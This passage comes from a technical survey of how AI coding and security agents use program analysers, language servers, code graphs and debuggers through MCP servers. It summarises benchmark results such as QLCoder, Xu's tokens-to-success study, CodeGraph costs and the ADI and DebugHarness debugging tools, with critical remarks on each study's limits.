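Narasimhan excluded the tool-loop results for Llama 3.3 70B because 36 of its 60 attempts failed for technical reasons, such as rate limits.

The form did better than raw queries with every model. For the larger Qwen model, almost all of the gain came from data-flow questions, which it answered correctly 71.4% of the time with the form and 33.3% with raw queries. The form has one slot for the source and another for the sink, so the model only had to identify the two ends of the flow. The two designs tied at 44.4% on the combined tasks. The smaller models gained little because 35% to 47% of their attempts never produced a valid form.

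The tool loop performed worst and used the most tokens. On Qwen 72B it used about eight times as many tokens as the form on average and four times as many at the median, because a few very long attempts raised the average. Eight of the 60 attempts reached the ten-step limit without an answer. In others, the agent fetched a large result and reasoned wrongly about it, or got the right result from a tool and misreported it in the final answer. The loop solved 6 of the 20 tasks at least once, while the form solved those six and seven more. Narasimhan suspects that small errors compound from step to step.

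Several features of the experiment favoured the form. Narasimhan wrote the form's translator by hand to cover all 20 tasks, but does not claim the same coverage for the loop's five tools, one of which accepted raw queries. Narasimhan scored raw queries and forms by comparing two Joern outputs, whereas the loop had to reproduce Joern's output in a text answer, where formatting could make a correct answer count as wrong. With a more lenient match, the loop's score on Qwen 72B rose to 35%, still the lowest of the three approaches.

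These 2024 models were weak at long chains of steps, which probably hurt the loop most. Each task was also a single question of the kind the form was designed to handle. One form could not have worked for the libtiff investigation, because the agent had to read the pointer calculation before it knew which variable to trace.

The result still suggests to server authors that, when a question recurs and its parts are known, one tool with a well-designed schema is likely to work better than several small tools that the model has to combine. An MCP server can offer such a tool alongside its simpler operations, and the agent can call it repeatedly during an investigation.

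### Helping a model write real queries

Fixed tools cannot cover every analysis, because many depend on the project. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) studied false alarms from CodeQL in Java projects and changed its queries to suppress the common kinds. The changes removed 81.8% of the 500 false alarms studied, but only 15.8% of the reported findings in the full set of results. Much of what makes a finding harmless is specific to one project, such as its own authentication code. An agent that can write or adapt queries could supply this project-specific knowledge.

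QLCoder, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QLCoder*, writes complete CodeQL queries with the kind of help that a programmer gets from an editor. Its input is a known vulnerability: the public description, the vulnerable version of the project and the patched one. Its output should be a query that recognises the mistake. Wang and colleagues call a query Q successful if it meets three conditions:

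1. Q compiles and runs.
2. On the vulnerable version, at least one path that Q reports passes through code that the patch changed.
3. On the patched version, no path that Q reports passes through that code.

In symbols, where ΔV stands for the changed code and Q(P) for the set of paths that Q reports on program P, the last two conditions are:

```
there is a path π in Q(P_vulnerable) with π ∩ ΔV ≠ ∅
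for every path π in Q(P_patched),         π ∩ ΔV = ∅
```

The third condition is hard to meet. The simple taint rule from earlier would fail it, because that rule still raises an alarm after someone adds `if (n > 16) n = 16;` to the dash-drawing program. A successful query has to recognise the new line as a safeguard.

The agent uses MCP to access CodeQL's language server and a searchable document store. The language server's tools complete partly written names, show documentation, find definitions and list errors in the current draft. The document store holds the CodeQL reference for the installed version, sample queries, descriptions of vulnerability types, and syntax-tree excerpts from the patched files.

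QLCoder works in rounds. The agent starts from a query template and may make up to 50 tool calls before it submits a draft. A separate program then compiles the draft, runs it on both versions of the project and reports what it matched and missed. The next round starts a new conversation containing only the goal, the last draft and this report. QLCoder stops after ten unsuccessful rounds.

Some of these limits came from failed designs. When the agent could compile and run queries at any time, it did so constantly, and each run was slow. Web search filled the context with loosely related pages. When the agent had more tools, it chose poorly among them. Keeping the full history across rounds made the prompts long and the results worse. Wang and colleagues report these observations without measurements.

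With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, QLCoder produced a successful query for 94 of 176 (53.4%) vulnerabilities in Java projects. A query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average. The success rate was 57.7% for vulnerabilities from before 2025 and 46.2% for those from 2025, most of which came after the model's training data ended.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, on a sample of 20 vulnerabilities:

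| Version | Successful queries |
|---|---|
| Full QLCoder | 50% |
| Without the language server | 25% |
| Without the documentation and sample queries | 20% |
| Without the syntax-tree excerpts | 25% |
| Claude Code with feedback between rounds, but no tools | 10% |

Each vulnerability is worth five percentage points, so these rows represent 10, 5, 4, 5 and 2 successes. That is decent evidence that the tools helped as a group, but far too little to tell which one mattered most. The version without tools often flagged both the vulnerable code and the fixed code.

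In a second sample of 20 vulnerabilities, the benefit of QLCoder varied by model. It raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4 from 10% to 35%, and that of GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort from 0% to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 0% even though more of its queries compiled, so help with the query language did not give it an understanding of the vulnerabilities.

Wang and colleagues also compare QLCoder with CodeQL's standard queries, using the F1 score, which combines the share of findings that are correct with the share of vulnerabilities found. QLCoder scores 0.70 and the standard queries 0.073. The comparison favours QLCoder, because it was given the patch for each vulnerability, while the standard queries are meant to find unknown ones. QLCoder's queries are better used to look for the same mistake elsewhere. With one such query, the researchers found two unknown bugs in two other projects.

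Models from 2026 still needed help with CodeQL. In September 2026, Sajadi and colleagues asked Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to modify CodeQL queries so that they no longer raised a particular false alarm. Without guidance, each agent succeeded on 28% of 50 tasks, and 30% to 36% of the queries compiled. With a relevant template, one agent succeeded on 56% and the other on 62%, and more than 90% of the queries compiled. A template is similar to a form, which suggests that Narasimhan's finding about structure still holds for stronger models, at least with CodeQL.

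*ARQ* (August 2026) also gives its agent CodeQL's language server through MCP. To improve queries for C and C++, one agent writes test programs, and ARQ compares CodeQL's result on each program with a sanitizer's. The sanitizer's result serves as the correct answer, so ARQ can improve queries without a known vulnerability. *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions* (2026) describes Merlin, which instead generates its own tests for each query it writes.

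### Slither-MCP

An analyser may already produce results that suit an agent well. Slither is a static analyser for Solidity, the main language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Trail of Bits' *Level up your Solidity LLM tooling with Slither-MCP* describes a server that exposes part of Slither. Without learning a query language, an agent can fetch the source of a contract or function, list callers and callees, trace inheritance, find every function that implements a given signature, and run Slither's bug detectors.

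Trail of Bits illustrates the benefit with a project that has two token contracts, one for production and one for tests, which both define `transfer`. An agent that runs a text search for the function may open the test version. An agent that follows the imports itself may need several file reads, especially if the contract inherits `transfer` from another contract. Slither has already resolved the imports and inheritance, so a single call to `get_function_source` returns the code. Trail of Bits says this saves tokens and makes correct answers more likely, but publishes no measurements.

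Slither MCP's tools express uncertainty in a way that MCP itself does not provide. Each detector has an impact level and a confidence level, and the agent can filter on both. It can ask for high-impact, high-confidence findings first and treat the rest as leads to check. But because these ratings apply to the detector in general, they do not measure how likely a particular finding is to be real.

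### Servers for compiled programs

When source code is unavailable, as it can be when a security team examines malware or a vendor's software, the analyser has to reconstruct the program from its machine code. A disassembler translates the machine code into readable instructions, and a decompiler produces an approximation of C. According to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), most reverse-engineering agents work on decompiled code from Ghidra, a free toolkit from the US National Security Agency, or IDA Pro, a commercial one.

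Servers for binary analysis need tools that can change the analysis as well as read it. If someone compiles the dash-drawing program and strips out the names, the decompiler can still show a function that passes its second parameter to `memset` as a length, but only with placeholder names for the function and its parameters. Once the agent works out that the function fills a line, it can rename it `fill` and mark the second parameter as a size. The new names then appear wherever the program calls the function, which makes the code easier to read in later steps.

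angr's *MCP Server* documents such a server for angr-management, the graphical interface of the binary analyser angr. An agent can list functions, strings and imported symbols, find references to an address, build a call graph and decompile a function. It can also rename functions and variables, change types, set a function's signature and add comments. Every edit shows up at once in the window in front of the user, and a history panel lists each tool call with its arguments, duration and outcome. A person can therefore correct a misleading name before the agent builds on it. The agent can save its names and comments to a database file and load them again in a later session, after its own context has gone.

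The graphical interface holds one binary at a time, so its tools take no handle to identify it. This is the hidden state that the July 2026 specification discourages. The worst outcome would be an agent silently switching programs, which angr prevents by making `load_binary` fail until the agent closes the binary that is already open. To compare two binaries, the agent can use the server's second set of tools, which keep separate sessions outside the graphical interface.

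GhidraMCP, an open-source server for Ghidra, offers a similar set of tools. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026), an agent used it to load a binary, disassemble and decompile functions, rename symbols and refine data types. The researchers steered the agent towards the disassembly because a decompiler can make mistakes, and an agent that trusts its output carries those mistakes into every later decision. The disassembly is longer and harder to read, so this approach uses more tokens to gain accuracy. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) cites servers for Ghidra and for two commercial tools, IDA Pro and Binary Ninja.

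Ready-made tools also limit what an agent can do. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) used GhidraMCP to let a model work out how malware samples communicate. The model failed on some samples because the information it needed was in parts of the file that no GhidraMCP tool could read. The researchers added three tools for functions Ghidra already had, which were reading raw bytes at an address, reading a text string at an address, and listing the file's sections.

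## Do code-structure tools beat plain text search?

Without an analyser, an agent can still search code with grep, which prints every line containing a given piece of text and works on any project without preparation. In the controlled comparisons of 2026, code-structure tools helped agents locate faulty files in a very large codebase and find the callers of functions with common names. However, they seldom increased the number of bugs that agents fixed, and they did not reliably save money.

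### Two ways to find the uses of a function

Suppose the dash-drawing program has grown. A new file, `paint.c`, has a private function that is also called `fill`, and a comment in `line.h` mentions the original one. A grep for the whole word `fill` returns:

```
line.c:10:void fill(char *buf, int size) {
line.c:18:    fill(buf, width);
line.h:3:/* fill() trusts the caller to check size */
paint.c:4:static void fill(struct shape *s) {
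paint.c:22:    fill(&circle);
```

grep only compares characters, so it lists the unrelated function in `paint.c` alongside the one the agent wants.

A language server's "find references" query starts from a position in the code. The client sends a file, a line and a column, here those of `fill` on line 10 of `line.c`. The server has parsed the project and linked each name to its definition according to the rules of the language. It returns every place linked to the same definition:

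```
line.c:10:6
line.c:18:5
```

The results no longer include the unrelated `fill`, but they also omit the comment, which was the best clue to the overflow. Comments and strings don't count as references in the language, so a rename tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which relies on language servers, leaves both unchanged. The server also returns only locations, not code.

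*On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) recommends grep for broad exploration and a language server for precise navigation. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* ranks language servers among the most valuable investments for projects that use several languages, but gives no measurements.

### Counting tokens to success

Many toolmakers claim that language servers save tokens. In June 2026, Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, found almost no measurements behind the claim and ran a small study. Its main metric is tokens-to-success. For an agent configuration c that attempts task t in R separate runs:

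```
success(c, t) = successful runs / R

T2S(c, t)     = total tokens used in the successful runs
                / number of successful runs
```

An agent that gives up early uses few tokens, so Xu always reports the two numbers together. T2S still excludes the tokens used in failed runs.

Xu kept the model, prompt and tasks fixed and varied only the search tools. The first tasks were localization, which means naming the files that need to change. They came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues paired with the fixes that maintainers accepted. Xu used six issues from the Python library requests, with three runs per configuration. Claude Opus 4.8 gave these results:

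| Search tools | Success | Tokens to success |
|---|---|---|
| grep only | 100% | 920 |
| Language server only | 100% | 971 |
| Both, agent chooses | 100% | 919 |
| Both, prompt requires the server first | 89% | 945 |

The issues usually named the relevant function, so a text search found it quickly. When Opus could choose, it made 50 grep calls and no language-server calls. Even when told to use the server first, it made 51 grep calls and only 4 server calls. The last row therefore shows little about how well a server-first agent would do. Its lower success rate comes from two failed runs out of 18.

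Two other Claude models attempted the same tasks:

| Model | grep only | Language server only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 920 | 971 | +6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 606 | 1,319 | +118% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 11,911 | 8,799 | −26% |

Xu concludes that a language server helps weak models compensate for their limits but adds token overhead that grows with model strength. Haiku, the weakest of the three, fits this account. It struggled with grep's output, took more than 13 turns per task and saved tokens with the server. But Sonnet is weaker than Opus and had a far larger overhead, so the overhead did not grow with strength. The amounts are also tiny. Opus's 6% is 51 tokens, on tasks it solved with about three searches.

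### Ambiguous names

The language server did better when the task was to list every place that calls a given function. Xu scored the answers by precision (the share of reported call sites that were real) and recall (the share of real call sites that the agent reported). On five functions from the requests library, Opus reached a precision of 1.00 with the server and 0.76 with grep. Recall was almost identical, at 0.66 and 0.67. Runs with the server used 19% more tokens.

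The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks, because Xu took the correct answers from pyright, a Python language server, and the agent in this experiment was also using pyright. An agent that copied pyright's list could hardly report a false call site. grep's errors are more informative, because about a quarter of the call sites reported with it were comments, strings or unrelated functions with the same name.

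The size of the benefit depended on how distinctive a function's name was. Xu repeated the test on two TypeScript projects. In remeda, whose function names are distinctive, grep already had a precision of 1.00 and the server added nothing. In hono, a web framework with names such as `html` and `stream`, grep's precision was 0.51. There the server raised the combined F1 score from 0.451 to 0.697 and used 12% fewer tokens. The six functions tested in hono show the same pattern:

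| Function | Gain in F1 from the server | Precision with grep |
|---|---|---|
| `parseAccept` | 0.55 | 7% |
| `html` | 0.27 | 18% |
| `stream` | 0.43 | 25% |
| `getRuntimeKey` | 0.15 | 71% |
| `escapeToBuffer` | 0.08 | 84% |
| `decodeBase64` | none | 100% |

Part of this pattern is to be expected, since a tool that removes false matches cannot help where there are none. An agent can still use the pattern by running one quick grep, checking how many matches are irrelevant, and querying the language server only if the name is ambiguous.

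When free to choose their tools, the models used the language server in 0% to 6% of their searches for localization and 45% to 57% for listing call sites. But Opus's F1 score with free choice was 0.706, the same as with grep alone, so using the right tool about half the time did not improve its answers.

### Renames, and what a reference query should return

Xu also had Opus rename six helper functions, each used in two to six files. Xu judged each rename by running the code and searching for leftovers of the old name.

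| Search tool | Successful renames | Files read per run |
|---|---|---|
| grep | 100% | 4.3 |
| Language server, locations only | 67% | 15.2 |
| Language server, with the surrounding lines | 83% | 3.2 |

grep prints the matching line, which is often all the agent needs to make an edit. A bare location such as `line.c:18:5` does not show whether the line is a call, an import or a definition, so the agent has to open the file. Each extra read also means sending the whole conversation to the model again. Xu's fix was to return two lines of code on either side of each reference. This cut file reads by almost five times and token use by 19%.

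The remaining gap came from one function, `default_hooks`, whose name also appeared in a comment that the language server did not return. The program would have run correctly with the old name in that comment, so searching for leftover names was a stricter test than running the code. Someone who wants consistent documentation would still count the outdated comment as a mistake.

The server only reached these scores after Xu fixed two problems that an ordinary user might never notice. The first server Xu tried, python-lsp-server, found 5 of the 15 references to one function, whereas pyright found 14. But pyright returned only the definition until the files containing the other references were open. Waiting 40 seconds didn't help. Opening every source file did, but it took about 15 seconds per run in a project of only 19 files. A "find references" query on a partly loaded project returns an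 incomplete list without warning. Serena, an MCP server that wraps language servers, avoids this by building an index in advance and storing it on disk.

All of these suites were small. Most had five or six functions or issues, with two or three runs each. The libraries are also small and well known, so the models had probably seen them in training. The results are weak evidence of how the tools would perform on a private codebase with millions of lines.

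### Codebase-Memory: a graph built in advance

*Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server that builds a graph of a project before the agent queries it. The server parses the code with Tree-sitter, a fast parser that supports many languages, and stores functions, classes, calls and imports in a single database file. Its 14 tools let an agent search for a symbol, trace a chain of calls, fetch a function's source or write its own graph query. The server also watches the files and parses them again when they change, which addresses the stale-project problem described earlier.

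Parsing alone does not show which function a call refers to, so the server links calls to definitions with a series of increasingly loose rules, and some edges in the graph are guesses. It starts with the file's imports, giving those links a confidence of 0.95, and ends by matching similar names, with a confidence of 0.30 to 0.40. For Go, C and C++, it also infers types.

In March 2026, Vogel and colleagues asked two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.6, the same 12 kinds of question about one repository in each of 31 languages. One agent had the graph tools, while the other searched with grep and read files.

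| | Graph tools | Reading files |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Tokens per question | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Tool calls per question | 2.3 | 4.8 |

The graph agent matched or beat the file reader in 19 of the 31 languages on questions such as which functions have the most callers. Answering those with grep would require a separate search for each function. The file reader did better in 16 languages on questions that depended on the full source, and in 10 on questions that required finding every call site. The graph agent's worst result was 0.58, compared with 1.00 for the file reader, on a C project that relied heavily on macros, which the parser does not expand.

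By Xu's standard, the tenfold saving does not come from a like-for-like comparison, because the agent with the saving also gave worse answers. The questions also favoured the graph, since Vogel and colleagues paired each category with the tool meant to answer it. The first author graded all the answers. Vogel and colleagues recommend using the graph for questions about structure and file reading for details, which seems reasonable, but they did not test this hybrid.

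### CodeGraph and the price of a whole task

Answering a question is only part of fixing a bug. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of complete tasks in September 2026. After finding that agents often reread code they had already retrieved, they tested whether CodeGraph, a popular open-source code index, would reduce this waste.

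Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached CodeGraph through MCP. Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple research agent that works entirely through shell commands, ran it from the command line. Both received instructions to use CodeGraph as their main way of finding and reading symbols. The tasks were 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 87 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. This table shows the change in average cost per task, with an asterisk where the change exceeded the normal variation between runs:

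| Agent and model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | +8.3% | +12.2%* |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | −3.0% | −0.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | +28.1%* | +8.4%* |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | −3.3% | +13.0%* |

CodeGraph produced four clear cost increases and no clear saving. The share of tasks solved stayed about the same, except with Qwen on SWE-bench Verified, where it rose by 5.3 percentage points.

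In Claude Code, CodeGraph cut rereading by more than 75% and tool calls by 27% to 31%, as its makers intended. But its results averaged more than 5,000 tokens, 8 to 17 times the length of other search results, so total token use barely changed. Claude Code also normally hands some exploration to subagents, helper agents that here ran on the cheaper Haiku 4.5. With CodeGraph, it stopped using them, so Sonnet processed nearly the same total amount of text at three times Haiku's price per token.

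Mini-SWE-Agent's cost rose for a different reason. With MiniMax-M3, and with Qwen on SWE-bench Pro, it made about six CodeGraph calls per task and still ran almost all of its usual searches. With Sonnet, it replaced many ordinary searches, but the longer results cancelled out the savings.

The two Sonnet rows are not enough to show that MCP is the more expensive route, because the agents differ in many ways and the MCP tool returned far more text. Its main query added callers and dependencies to every match, while the shell command returned only the source. Tool authors who want to cut costs should probably start by shortening the results.

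### Five maps on four kinds of task

In the most systematic comparison, *How Should Agents See Code?*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (November 2026) built five MCP servers with similar tools but different representations of the code. One shows which definitions contain which, one shows calls, one shows imports, one searches comments and documentation, and a hybrid combines them. They compared each with an unmodified Claude Code running Haiku 4.5 at low effort.

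| Task | No map | Range across the five maps | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the faulty file among ten guesses, Linux kernel | 71.7% | 75.7% to 82.9% | −39% to −25% |
| Fix an issue, SWE-bench Pro | 49.0% | 44.3% to 50.6% | −26% to −17% |
| Patch a vulnerability, SecBench | 28.9% | 25.3% to 34.3% | −10% to +2% |
| Write a test that reproduces a bug, SWT-bench | 44.7% | 37.9% to 47.8% | +1% to +12% |

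The gains were clearest on the kernel tasks, which only required finding code. The agent with the hybrid map found the faulty file in 17 cases where the plain agent failed, and never the reverse. One of the bugs froze the kernel while it copied files to a network drive. The fault was two layers below the file-system code described in the report, and the call map connected the layers. In another case, a WiFi card hung when the computer went to sleep. The call map led the agent into power-management code and away from the card's driver, because no direct call connects that code to the driver. The plain agent found the driver by keyword and ranked it first.

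On SWE-bench Pro the agent often found the right file but wrote the wrong fix, and a map cannot help with that. On SecBench the call map looks best: the agent fixed 18 vulnerabilities only with the map and 9 only without it. If the two setups were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight.

Sepidband and colleagues ran each task once with each map. They told the agent to consult the map first and, on the repair tasks, forced one map query before it could read any files. The savings therefore come from the map and that rule together. They may also depend on the model, since only Haiku saved tokens in Xu's localization test. Hu and colleagues, using stronger models and a different tool, found no clear savings on the same repair benchmark.

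### Why agents keep using grep

Without a rule like that, agents often ignore structure tools. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an agent with an optional call-graph tool mostly used grep on 20 SWE-bench tasks. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no dependency-graph query in 58% of 88 runs, even though the prompt explicitly told it to make one before editing.

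Paipuru's results are weaker evidence for insisting that agents use a code graph than the scores suggest. The 30 tasks involved a small web application, and the score was the share of necessary files that the agent opened, which doesn't measure whether its edits were correct. On tasks where the necessary files shared no keywords with the request, agents with the graph scored 99.4% and agents without it scored 76.2%. But Paipuru had improved the prompt for these tasks, and every run used the tool. The prompt also told the agent to read every file the graph returned, so a high score followed almost automatically. On tasks where keywords were enough, a simple keyword ranking of the files scored 100% and the graph scored 88.9%.

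Xu suggests several reasons for the preference for grep. Training data contains many examples of people using grep and very few of programs querying language servers. Also, grep works everywhere and returns results immediately, while a language server may still be loading. These explanations are plausible but untested.

Instructions can change the habit, at least in some harnesses. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, agents used CodeGraph on 74% to 98% of tasks, but mainly to read source code. Queries about callers, callees or the effects of a change made up only 1% to 7% of the total, so the agents rarely asked the questions that text search handles badly.

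Lin and colleagues responded with a tool that analyses a Python project and writes the results into the source files as comments, where grep would find them. One such comment lists the functions that call the one below it. The agent needs no new tool, and the prompt never mentions the comments. *LARGER* (2026) follows similar reasoning. It argues that separate graph tools fragment an agent's search, so it delivers its graph evidence through ordinary text search.

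With GPT-5.1-codex, a 2025 model, the agent's top five guesses included every function that needed changing on 83.2% of SWE-bench Lite tasks without the comments and 85.4% with them. The comments increased input tokens by about 10%. Adding details about data flow and configuration raised token use to 30% above the baseline without improving the score. Even without the comments, the agent outperformed LocAgent, an agent designed around a code graph, which scored 59.5% on the same tasks with the same model, though the two agents differ in more than their search tools.

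Over ten runs on 50 tasks, the comments also roughly halved the variation in the agent's score. Lin and colleagues then took 80 harder tasks where the comments had changed the agent's list of functions, and gave both lists to the same repair agent. It fixed 48 bugs with the new lists and 38 with the old ones, which would be a gain of about two percentage points across the full set of 500 tasks.

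## How does an agent operate a debugger and other runtime tools?

Code maps helped agents find faulty files, but on SWE-bench Pro an agent often opened the right file and still wrote the wrong fix. A debugger can help with writing the fix because it shows which values the code produced. Agents can operate the debuggers that programmers use, such as GDB for C and C++ or pdb for Python, but in tests published in 2026 they did better with tools that return the history of a whole function call or replay a recorded run backwards.

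### The cost of stepping line by line

To see what `line_width` does with the argument 40 in the dash-drawing program, a programmer might type `break line_width`, `run 40`, `next`, `print n`, `next` and `finish`. Each command takes a programmer only a moment, but an agent normally makes a separate tool call for each one. Finding out that the function turned "40" into 40 and returned it therefore takes six model queries, each with a longer conversation than the last.

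*Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu et al., 2026) illustrates this problem with a real bug in astropy, an astronomy library for Python. The function `separability_matrix` checks whether the inputs and outputs of a mathematical model are independent. For models nested inside other models, it reported dependencies that don't exist. The bug doesn't cause a crash, so only the intermediate values can show where the calculation goes wrong.

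An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) first tried to fix the bug using only file editing and a shell. It reproduced the wrong matrix, patched the code based on a guess, ran the script again and got the same matrix. Given pdb, the same agent set a breakpoint and started stepping through the code. After 29 pdb interactions without clear progress, it decided to write a debugging script instead.

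On SWE-bench Verified, the pdb agent tried the debugger on 191 of 500 tasks. It used `next` about ten times per task and abandoned the attempt in 53% of those 191 tasks. Newer agents seldom choose to use a debugger. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026), agents that were free to choose took debugger actions in at most 6.2% of episodes on transformed programs.

### ADI: the history of one function call

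The Agent-centric Debugging Interface (ADI), which Xiang and colleagues built for Python, returns everything that happened during one function call in a single reply. They call this reply a frame lifetime trace and define it as a tuple:

```
trace = (id, caller, arguments, return value, steps)
step  = (line number, statement, changed variables, function called)
```

The `id` combines the function's name with a counter, so `_cstack#2` is the second call of `_cstack` during the run. If ADI supported C, its trace of `line_width` would look roughly like this:

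```
line_width#1, called by main#1
text = "40"
6  int n = atoi(text);    n: new, 40
7  if (n < 0) n = 0;
8  return n;
returned 40
```

One tool call now gives the agent what took six with GDB. The agent moves between traces with a small set of commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `break`, `clear` | set or remove a breakpoint on a function, optionally with a condition |
| `continue`, `prev` | go to the next or previous call that matches a breakpoint |
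| `step-into`, `step-out` | go to a call named by its identifier, or to the current call's caller |
| `call-tree` | list the calls below the current one, with arguments and return values |
| `execute` | run one statement at a chosen line of a chosen call |

In the astropy bug, the agent would first request the call tree below `_separable`. The tree shows that `_cstack#2` receives correct matrices and returns a wrong one. The agent then sets a breakpoint on `_cstack` with a condition, that both arguments are 2 × 2 arrays, which skips the calls that don't matter. The resulting trace contains the faulty statement:

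```
right = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]
245  cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = 1
     cright: now [[0, 0], [0, 0], [1, 1], [1, 1]]
```

Line 245 should copy `right` into the last two rows of `cright`, but it fills them with ones. The agent confirms this by printing the matrices with a final `execute`, and the fix is to assign `right` instead of 1.

Recording every line of a whole program would be too slow, so ADI runs the program several times and records a little each time:

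1. The agent supplies a command that starts the program, usually a short script that reproduces the bug.
2. ADI runs it once and notes only which functions ran, in what order.
3. The agent's navigation command selects one call from that list.
4. ADI runs the program again, tracing individual lines only inside the selected call, and returns the trace.
5. The next command moves to another call, and ADI repeats step 4.

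The session therefore has a compact state, which Xiang and colleagues write as Σ = (B, T, i). B is the set of breakpoints, T is the ordered list of calls, and i is the position of the call under inspection. `continue` changes only i:

```
i' = the smallest j > i such that call T[j] matches a breakpoint in B
     (or i, if there is none)
```

On average, ADI ran the program 5.19 times per task, which took about four seconds in total. Rerunning the program works only if it behaves the same way each time, which rules out many multithreading bugs. To keep replies short, ADI shows only the first and last passes through a large loop. A value that goes wrong on pass 500 of 1,000 would not appear in the trace, though the agent can use `execute` to inspect a specific pass if it knows which one to ask for.

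### ADI's results on SWE-bench

Xiang and colleagues tested a basic agent with ADI, with pdb, and without a debugger. The table shows the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks each version solved and its average cost per task.

| Model | No debugger | pdb | ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.0%, $1.02 | 55.8%, $1.62 | 63.8%, $1.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.4%, $0.49 | 45.0%, $0.89 | 51.2%, $0.58 |
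| GPT-4o | 32.6%, $0.87 | 31.2%, $1.09 | 36.2%, $0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.2% | 28.4% | 31.4% |

pdb changed the score by no more than seven tasks in either direction and made every attempt more expensive. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) later reached a similar verdict when it compared pdb with a shell.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ADI solved 62 tasks that the agent without a debugger failed, and failed 18 that the other agent solved. Each configuration ran once, but a split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence that ADI beats Claude Tools, Anthropic's own agent for the same model, is much weaker, because ADI solved only three more tasks (319 against 316).

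As an add-on to two existing agents, ADI raised the number of solved tasks by 6.2% to 18.5%. These are relative gains, and in percentage points they are smaller:

| Agent and model | Solved without ADI | Solved with ADI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 264 | 292 | 5.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 108 | 128 | 4.0 |
| AutoCodeRover, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 231 | 248 | 3.4 |
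| AutoCodeRover, GPT-4o | 192 | 204 | 2.4 |

The scores without ADI match previously published ones, so some of these gains probably come from ordinary differences between runs rather than from ADI. The models in both tables date from 2024 or 2025, so the gains may not carry over to current ones.

Xiang and colleagues also tested the trace on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adding one part at a time. The agent solved 130 tasks without any trace, 142 with the executed lines and changed variables, 145 when the arguments were added, and 152 when the return value was added too. With this model, the agent used the call tree, which solves the astropy bug, in only 16 tasks, and `execute` in 44. One of those 44 was a Django bug in which templates ignored a setting called `autoescape`. The agent injected a single statement that printed the setting from two objects, and it was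 true in one and false in the other.

Xiang and colleagues expect ADI to help less with concurrency bugs, memory leaks and faults spread over many short calls. Memory errors in C are also hard to debug because the mistake is often far from the crash.

### DebugHarness: running a crash backwards

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Debugharness*, built an agent for memory errors in C and C++. DebugHarness starts with an input that crashes the program, the sanitizer's report and the project's tests. It can look up code through a language server, and it reaches three debugging tools through MCP over stdio:

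- GDB sets breakpoints, steps, and reads memory.
- pwndbg, an extension to GDB, displays the heap, the region from which `malloc` hands out memory.
- rr, a record-and-replay tool from Mozilla, records one run of a program and replays it identically as often as needed. In a replay, the debugger can also move backwards.

Running a program backwards matters more to an agent than to a person. An agent that steps too far with GDB alone loses the state it wanted to see and must restart the program. With rr, it can go back to that state by issuing `reverse-continue`.

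mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby language, had a bug that needs this ability, CVE-2022-1286. The sanitizer reports a crash in `vm.c`, where the interpreter calls a Ruby method through a pointer. The fault lies in another file. To avoid looking up the same method repeatedly, mruby keeps recent lookups in a cache. When a program deletes a method, `mrb_remove_method` in `class.c` removes it from the class but leaves it in the cache, so a later call follows a pointer to something that no longer exists. `mrb_remove_method` has already returned by the time of the crash, so it is missing from the sanitizer's chain of calls, just as `line_width` was in the dash-drawing example.

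An agent that only reads code gets as far as the crashing line and tends to patch it there. PatchAgent, an earlier repair agent that navigates code through a language server, lists this bug among its known failures. Sun and colleagues describe how DebugHarness handles it:

1. It pauses the program just before the failing call and reads the pointer `m`.
2. It finds that `m` came from the method cache and is stale, which rules out a buffer of the wrong size.
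3. It sets a watchpoint, which stops the program whenever a chosen piece of memory changes, and follows the cached entry back through the run.
4. It arrives at the method's removal in `class.c`, where nothing clears the cache.
5. It adds the missing call to `mrb_mc_clear_by_class`.

DebugHarness reads the error type from the sanitizer's report and adds matching debugging advice to the prompt. For a stack buffer overflow, the advice is to run the program backwards in rr and find how the index or copy length grew past the buffer. For a use-after-free, where a program accesses memory it has already released, the advice is to examine the heap's records and the order of events. The prompt also requires the model to state a hypothesis and check it before editing any code.

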